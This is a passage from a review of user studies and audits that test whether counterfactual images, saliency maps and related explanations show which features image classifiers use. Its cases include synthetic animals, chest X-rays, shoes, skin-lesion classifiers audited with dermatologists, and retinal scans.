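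Of the 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers. They judged whether each of five attributes was relevant or irrelevant to the network, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers had established the correct answers by changing one attribute at a time and recording the network's response. In the table, "class changed" is how often changing the attribute altered the predicted animal. R² measures how consistently a change in the attribute pushed the output in one direction, where 1 is completely consistent. The last three columns show how many people in each group judged the attribute correctly.

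| Attribute | Class changed | R² | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.00 | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |

Overall, the counterfactual group was right 84.5% of the time and the grid group 80.8%, a difference that was not significant. But counterfactuals helped people notice that colour mattered. This is good evidence that counterfactual images can reveal a feature that shares its pixels with another, although the researchers had not planned to compare the groups on individual attributes.

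Counterfactuals also made people worse at judging whether the background was relevant. A separate network measured a small change in the background of the counterfactual images, averaging 0.045, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one participants mentioned this change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. Another 29 saw no change. So even a small unwanted change in a counterfactual image can lead some people to the wrong feature.

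Those 12 people may have been partly right. Changing the background altered the network's output by a median of 0.523, almost as much as changing the shape of the blocks did (0.577). The main difference is that changing the background did not push the output in a consistent direction. It is reasonable to call such a feature "irrelevant", but the background did affect the output.

People who saw concepts did worse than guessing. One of them described the problem with co-located features, saying that the animal was highlighted and the background was not, "so it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Concept methods may do better elsewhere, because here even the five concepts chosen for the display correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34).

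The grid's success weakens the case for counterfactual generators, because the grid needs no generative model. Sorting real photographs by the classifier's output is easy, and people can look for what changes from one end to the other. But the grid succeeded on Two4Two, which contains animals in nearly every combination of colour and shape. If every bird with a red wing in a collection also has stripes, sorting the photographs will not show whether the classifier relies on the red wing or the stripes.

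Adding a saliency-map group to this experiment would most directly test whether people can tell which of several features in the same region a classifier uses. Sixt and colleagues say they made colour and shape overlap partly to challenge saliency maps, but they did not test how people would cope with them.

### Radiologists

Medical experts know what a disease looks like, so they may be able to tell from an explanation when a classifier is relying on the wrong thing. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* with two radiologists, one of whom appears to be a co-author. Their method, an earlier form of the one used on the nose classifiers, turns a chest X-ray into a short looping animation in which the features behind the classifier's prediction gradually fade.

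The radiologists looked at 240 X-rays in which the classifier had found one of six conditions, and it was wrong about half of them. They saw each X-ray twice, once with three gradient-based maps and once with the animation and a heatmap of what changed in it. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. A useful explanation should raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones.

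With the animation, their confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher on average (p = 0.01). Their confidence in wrong predictions was 0.04 points higher, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues say this raises concerns about overconfidence, but add that some of the X-rays may have been mislabeled.

These are small changes on a five-point scale, and two readers are too few to show how radiologists in general would respond. The animation also came with its own heatmap, so the study can't isolate the effect of the counterfactual images.

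The animations helped most with masses, according to *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a later summary of the same experiment. Confidence rose by 0.25 points when the classifier was right and fell by 0.15 when it was wrong. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, the rise was 0.23 and the fall was 0.03.

The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin, for a mass. The animation showed the port shrinking, which made the mistake obvious. But as with pacemakers, an accurate map could also have revealed the mistake.

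One radiologist was also sure that the classifier sometimes predicted a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, based on a chest tube in the image. Doctors treat the condition with these tubes, so a tube can reveal the diagnosis even when the air is hard to see. The radiologist was commenting on the classifier in general and did not attribute this belief to the animations.

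Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, found a more favourable result for counterfactuals when they tested radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty). They compared no explanation, a saliency map, an image from an ordinary CycleGAN, and their own counterfactual images. Only their own counterfactuals significantly improved the residents' understanding of the classifier's decision compared with no explanation.

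CycleGAN also produces altered X-rays, so it should have helped too if people simply liked seeing them. But the residents rated their own understanding, which is weaker evidence than a test with right and wrong answers. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) warns that people in such studies tend to overestimate how well they understand a model.

### Shoes, and images that keep the same class

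Results for counterfactuals were less encouraging in a study of alterfactual images, which change only features that don't affect the classifier's decision. Mertes and colleagues divided 131 people aged 18 to 29 into four groups. One group saw only the original pictures of boots and sneakers, and the other three also saw counterfactual images, alterfactual images or both. Participants predicted how the classifier would label eight pictures, half of which it had misclassified. They then rated how relevant four features were to its decisions.

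Participants who saw only alterfactual images predicted better than those who saw no explanation (d = 0.79) or only counterfactuals (d = 0.51). Those who saw both kinds of image also did better than the same two groups (d = 0.97 and 0.69). Counterfactuals alone did not significantly improve predictions compared with no explanation.

This result differs sharply from the pneumonia study's, although both studies tested predictions in much the same way. One possible reason is that the changes to the shoes were subtler than the edits to the X-rays. People also already know what boots and sneakers look like, so they had less to learn from the images. The comparisons differed too, since the counterfactual X-rays only had to do better than maps, while the counterfactual shoes had to do better than no explanation.

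The alterfactual images may also have revealed some of the classifier's answers. If a boot misclassified as a sneaker was changed to look more like a typical sneaker, participants could have guessed the classifier's answer without knowing the reason for it.

None of the explanations significantly improved people's judgments of which features mattered. The relevant features were the presence of a shaft and a raised heel, and the irrelevant ones were the shaft's width and the shoe's colour and pattern. Mertes and colleagues note that even people who saw no explanations did very well on these questions, which left little room for improvement.

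The answers that the researchers counted as correct may also be wrong. They chose the four features from their experience of training the classifier and from maps made with LIME and SHAP, another method that assigns scores to parts of an image. A map that highlights the shaft can't show whether the shaft's presence matters but its width does not. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain they chose the right features. Changing each feature separately, as Sixt and colleagues did, would have given a more reliable answer.

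An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using a made-up classifier and numerical data, found the reverse. Alterfactual explanations improved people's judgments of which features mattered to the classifier but had little effect on their predictions of its answers. People can evidently learn to predict a classifier's answers without learning which features it uses, and vice versa, so a study that measures only one of these doesn't show whether people have learned the other.

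### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies do little to settle how maps compare with counterfactual images, because most of them test only one of the two or ask people which they prefer. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 participants four heatmaps of the same photograph at once and asked which gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. It told them to favour maps that highlighted relevant pixels without being too broad. Their choices can show which map best matches people's idea of where the object is, but the participants had no way of knowing what the network had used.

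In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated gradient maps from networks trained in three ways. They said how strongly they agreed that a map gave enough information to understand the decision and that it made them trust the classification. Someone who sees a crisp outline of a shirt might well agree with both statements without knowing whether the network responded to the shirt's shape or its fabric.

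*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has a more rigorous design. Participants learned to predict how a simulated classifier would label graphs of values over time, using heatmaps meant to mark the part that determined each label. The researchers set the overlap between the marked part and the part that really determined the label at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, which separates the effect of a map's accuracy from the effect of having a map at all. A similar experiment with photographs could test the ambiguity directly by keeping the maps perfectly accurate and varying whether colour or texture determined the label.

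People might also learn more if they could choose the edits themselves. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) explored this with 24 participants and a bird classifier. Participants could swap one of the bird's attributes for another and see how the picture and the explanation changed, much like recolouring the red wing and checking the result. But the explanations were mock-ups that the researchers had prepared in advance, so participants never had to deal with a generator that changed the stripes along with the colour. The edits also supplemented heatmaps and other explanations rather than replacing them.

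In medicine, newer work has concentrated on making counterfactual images convincing. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), experts could hardly tell generated images of the retina from real ones. Realism matters because a doctor may dismiss an image that looks artificial, but a realistic image can still include changes that did not affect the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) presents a method meant to help clinicians understand how a model fails, but leaves for future work the question of whether they find its images useful.

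## Auditing medical classifiers whose visual features overlap

Doctors judge a dark spot on the skin by how dark it is, how many colours it contains and whether it has an atypical pigment network, which is an irregular mesh of brown lines. These features overlap in the image, so a heatmap that highlights the spot cannot show which of them a classifier responded to.

Medicine also has established checklists of features that count as evidence of a disease, so researchers can compare what a classifier uses with what doctors use. DeGrave's doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), recounts that programmers once wrote such checklists directly into software for skin lesions. They knew which features the software used because they had chosen them. A neural network learns its own features, so its developers have to work out afterwards what they are.

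### Explanation or validation

Supporters of explainable AI hope it will build trust among health workers, make decisions transparent and reduce bias. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to achieve these goals when a doctor is making a decision about an individual patient. They prefer rigorous validation, which means measuring a classifier's performance on data from both the source it was developed on and other sources. They also warn against making explanations a requirement for clinical use.

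When a heatmap highlights a mole, a doctor has to guess which of the mole's features the network used. Many doctors would probably guess the feature they would have used themselves, and the map would then seem to confirm their judgment even if the network had used something else.

Validation avoids the guesswork because it counts errors whatever their cause. But it doesn't show why a classifier fails or which changes in lighting, camera or patients will make it fail. Counterfactual images can help answer these questions if experts study hundreds of them to learn how a classifier generally behaves. DeGrave presents his method as a tool for this kind of large-scale audit and says it doesn't directly apply to decisions about single patients.

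### Five skin classifiers and ten generators

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers on telling melanomas from benign spots that resemble them. DeepDerm re-creates a well-known academic classifier from 2017. ModelDerm is an academic classifier from 2018, and a later version received approval for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller copy of the winning entry in a 2020 competition. The preprint of the study is titled *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, in December 2023. DeGrave's dissertation contains a revised text that is more cautious than the preprint on several points.

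The researchers first validated the five classifiers on 282 images from Stanford clinics that none of them had seen in training. All five performed unsatisfactorily. That alone is a good reason not to rely on them, but it does not explain what went wrong.

They also drew heatmaps for SIIM-ISIC with three methods, one of them Grad-CAM. The heatmaps showed only that the classifier might be focusing on the lesion, and even that result was not consistent across methods. Counterfactual images of the same lesions suggested that the classifier was influenced by darker pigment, multiple colours, redness and a blue-white veil (a hazy bluish area that doctors associate with melanoma).

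To make the counterfactual images, they trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection had 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The other had 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator G receives an image x and a target c for the classifier's output, and it learns to minimise

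L = L_GAN + 3L_rec + L_f

L_f measures how far the classifier's output for the altered image is from the target. L_GAN rewards realistic images, and L_rec keeps the altered image close to the original, much as GANterfactual's cycle-consistency and identity losses do.

The researchers generated a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each image by setting the target to 0.05 and then to 0.95. In one example, Scanoma's output was 0.82 for the original, 0.08 for the benign version and 0.94 for the malignant one. Comparing the two versions with each other, instead of with the original, helps rule out side effects that the generator adds to every image.

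These edits are larger than needed to change the prediction. The researchers lowered the weight on L_rec from 100 to 3, at which point people could see the differences.

### Discouraging irrelevant edits

DeGrave and colleagues adapted an older method, Progressive Exaggeration, in which a discriminator checks whether an altered image looks like real images that receive the target output. If the images that a classifier calls benign tend to show more hair, this check rewards the generator for adding hair to a benign version, even if the classifier ignores hair. GANterfactual's discriminators have much the same effect. In DeGrave and colleagues' version, the discriminator checks only whether the altered image looks like a real image from the collection, whatever its class.

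The researchers tested this change with an artificial clue. They trained a classifier on images without red dots, so it could not have learned to use them. Then they added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generators' training data. The generator with the old discriminator altered the dot when it edited an image, which could have misled people into thinking the dot mattered to the classifier. The generator with the new discriminator left the dot unchanged.

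DeGrave and colleagues conclude that each feature that differs between a benign and a malignant version matters to the classifier. I don't think this evidence fully supports that conclusion.

The generator can easily leave a dot in the corner unchanged, but the features of a lesion share the same pixels. The discriminator still rejects combinations that rarely occur in real skin, so the generator may have to change two features together to keep an image realistic.

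### What two dermatologists saw

Two dermatologists, both co-authors with six years of experience, first rejected images with visible flaws. To compare the classifiers on the same lesions, the researchers kept an image only if its altered versions were usable for all five. The final set had 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical images, which made 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

The dermatologists worked separately, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was "malignant". For each pair, they chose the image more likely to show a melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each had judged 100 pairs, the team sorted the descriptions into a common list, which the dermatologists could still add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole task would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

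Their choices generally matched the classifiers' outputs, except that they agreed with ModelDerm on dermoscopic images less often than expected by chance. They agreed most with Scanoma, although other classifiers were more accurate.

According to DeGrave, the two dermatologists usually agreed on whether a feature had an effect and in which direction. They were less consistent in how often they noted it, so the frequencies are only a rough guide.

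The table sorts the ten differences they noted most often for each classifier in dermoscopic images.

| Classifier | Lesion | Surrounding skin | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Darker pigment, atypical pigment network, number of colours, structureless areas, blue-white veil, patchiness | Redness, visible small vessels, brown spots | Pink tint |
| ModelDerm | Darker pigment, redness, number of colours, pigmented area, structureless areas, blue-white veil, strawberry pattern | Skin grooves, hair | Pink tint |
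| Scanoma | Darker pigment, atypical pigment network, number of colours, structureless areas, blue-white veil | Skin grooves, net-like pattern, visible small vessels, brown spots | Pink tint |
| SSCD | Darker pigment, atypical pigment network, patchiness, number of colours, structureless areas, pores, white spots | Brown spots | Pink tint, blurriness |
| SIIM-ISIC | Darker pigment, blue-white veil, redness, number of colours, white streaks, scale | Redness, hair, darker skin | Pink tint |

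The dermatologists recorded the pink tint as a feature of the surrounding skin, but it often covered the image evenly, as a change in lighting or camera settings would.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, in both kinds of image. It usually went with a malignant prediction, as it would for a dermatologist. For ModelDerm, the association was reversed on dermoscopic images, which its training data did not include.

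Atypical pigment networks are among the top ten features for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD, but not for ModelDerm or SIIM-ISIC. A heatmap could not have shown this difference. If the generators had changed the pigment network only as a by-product of darkening the lesion, we would expect it to be prominent for all five classifiers. When the researchers retrained generators from scratch, the same features varied, so the difference between classifiers is less likely to be due to chance differences between generators.

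The classifiers differed more in how they responded to the surrounding skin. Brown spots were associated with malignant predictions in some classifiers and benign predictions in others. Hair was usually associated with benign predictions in dermoscopic images, but sometimes with malignant ones in clinical photographs. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the two dermatologists, told Stanford HAI that a classifier had made an "incorrect association between melanoma likelihood and hairiness".

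A feature outside the lesion may still be a reasonable basis for a diagnosis. DeGrave notes that hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is, and that brown spots can reflect sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma. He also cites a study that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around benign moles.

In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference overall, and it consistently accompanied malignant predictions. The darkening sometimes formed a rim around the lesion, deepened a shadow, or covered all the visible skin. Dimmer lighting and a darker skin tone can look alike in a photograph, so the counterfactual images do not show which of them the classifiers responded to. Either would be worrying, because camera designs often favour light skin, so a classifier sensitive to exposure may also work less well for people with dark skin.

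### Changing the tint alone

DeGrave and colleagues could not confirm most of these findings by changing one feature at a time. They had no reliable way to add or remove an atypical pigment network, for example, without altering something else.

They could do it for the pink tint, which software can change by a formula. They converted all 20,260 dermoscopic images to a colour system that stores lightness separately from hue and saturation, shifted only the hue and saturation, and converted the images back. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, consistent with the counterfactual images. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output.

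This is strong evidence that tint affects the predictions, and it shows why the frequency of a noted difference is a poor measure of its influence. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs, but changing the tint moved DeepDerm's output most. The test recoloured the whole image, including the lesion, so it does not isolate the effect of the surrounding skin's colour. It also did not directly check the lesion's darkness, colours or pigment network, which are the features that overlap most.

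DeGrave tried a similar test for brightness, hoping to separate lighting from skin tone. He changed the brightness of the clinical photographs in three ways, and the conclusions varied considerably with the method. The conclusions did not vary considerably when he changed tint in three ways.

### Eye and chest images

The dermatologists had to pick out the differences from images in which several features might have changed at once. Oran Lang of Google Research and colleagues used StylEx, which can show each attribute in a separate edit. They applied it to photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye, and to chest X-rays, in the preprint *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), followed by a journal article in 2024. Fahad, Rabbi and colleagues summarise this work in a review, *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* (2025).

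After StylEx finds the attributes that most affect a classifier, experts suggest what those attributes might mean. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a post with the same title as the preprint, describe the experts as an interdisciplinary group. The range of disciplines matters because a doctor alone might not recognise when a visible attribute reflects how people live or how a clinic takes its pictures.

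DeGrave and colleagues wanted to know whether existing classifiers used features that dermatologists would accept, while Lang and colleagues also hoped to find signals that experts did not yet know about. Lang and colleagues treat the experts' interpretations as hypotheses for further study. The experts still have to watch for StylEx controls that change two overlapping features at once.

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) focused on whether counterfactual images of the retina are realistic and medically meaningful. Their diffusion model adds or removes signs of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Ten ophthalmologists and AI researchers tried to pick the generated image out of three and succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

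In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether images showed retinopathy serious enough for a referral. They were right for 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactual ones, so the edits evidently contained signs that doctors recognise. The researchers had chosen especially realistic counterfactuals for this test. The result also does not show that the classifier relied only on those signs.

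The researchers' method also makes the edits harder to use in an audit. When an ordinary classifier alone guided the diffusion model, the added lesions were often hardly noticeable, so the researchers combined it with a second classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, whose gradients produce clearer lesions. The second classifier was less accurate (90.0% against 92.4%). Because both classifiers guide the edit, a lesion in the finished image may partly reflect what the second one responds to, not only what the audited classifier responds to.

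Optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section, are a good example of overlapping features. Disease can leave cavities in these layers and change their thickness. When the method turned a badly diseased scan into a "healthy" one, it tended to fill the cavities with normal-looking tissue but leave the thickness abnormal. Ophthalmologists picked out these "healthy" scans 66.7% of the time.

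Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to use texture and ignore thickness. The diffusion model may instead be poor at changing thickness. Editing thickness alone would help decide between these explanations.

### Causes, missed changes and newer classifiers

An audit can show what changes a classifier's output, but not what causes a disease. CHAI, a British research hub, warns in *Causality in Explainable AI* that people may mistake the causes of a classification for causes in the real world. A pink tint changes the predictions of skin classifiers without affecting the skin. Brown spots may be useful evidence of melanoma because sun exposure contributes to both, but removing the spots would not lower the risk. Fahad and colleagues likewise note that Lang's method was not designed to establish causes.

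The dermatologists may also have missed changes or lacked words for them. DeGrave points out that networks can predict sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find hard to do, and that researchers have only partly explained how. A classifier could use a similarly obscure pattern in skin. The dermatologists would then describe the changes they recognised, and their list would look complete even though it omitted that pattern.

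The audit may miss other features because the generators rarely change them. DeGrave suspects that his generators seldom alter the size of a lesion, since similar models struggle with large changes in shape. Size could still matter a great deal to a classifier, as it did in the LIMEcraft example, where enlarging a mole made melanoma the most likely class. The audit also cannot show how features combine, such as whether dark pigment and an atypical network each raise the output alone or only together.

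The results may not apply to newer classifiers. The versions tested date from 2023 or earlier, and the developers of ModelDerm declined to share their latest version. Even among the five audited classifiers, the features around the lesion had different and sometimes opposite effects, so one classifier's results are a poor guide to another's. Auditing a new classifier the same way would require access to its weights and a week to a month to train each generator on one graphics card of the kind the researchers used. Two dermatologists would then need about five hours each to compare the images.
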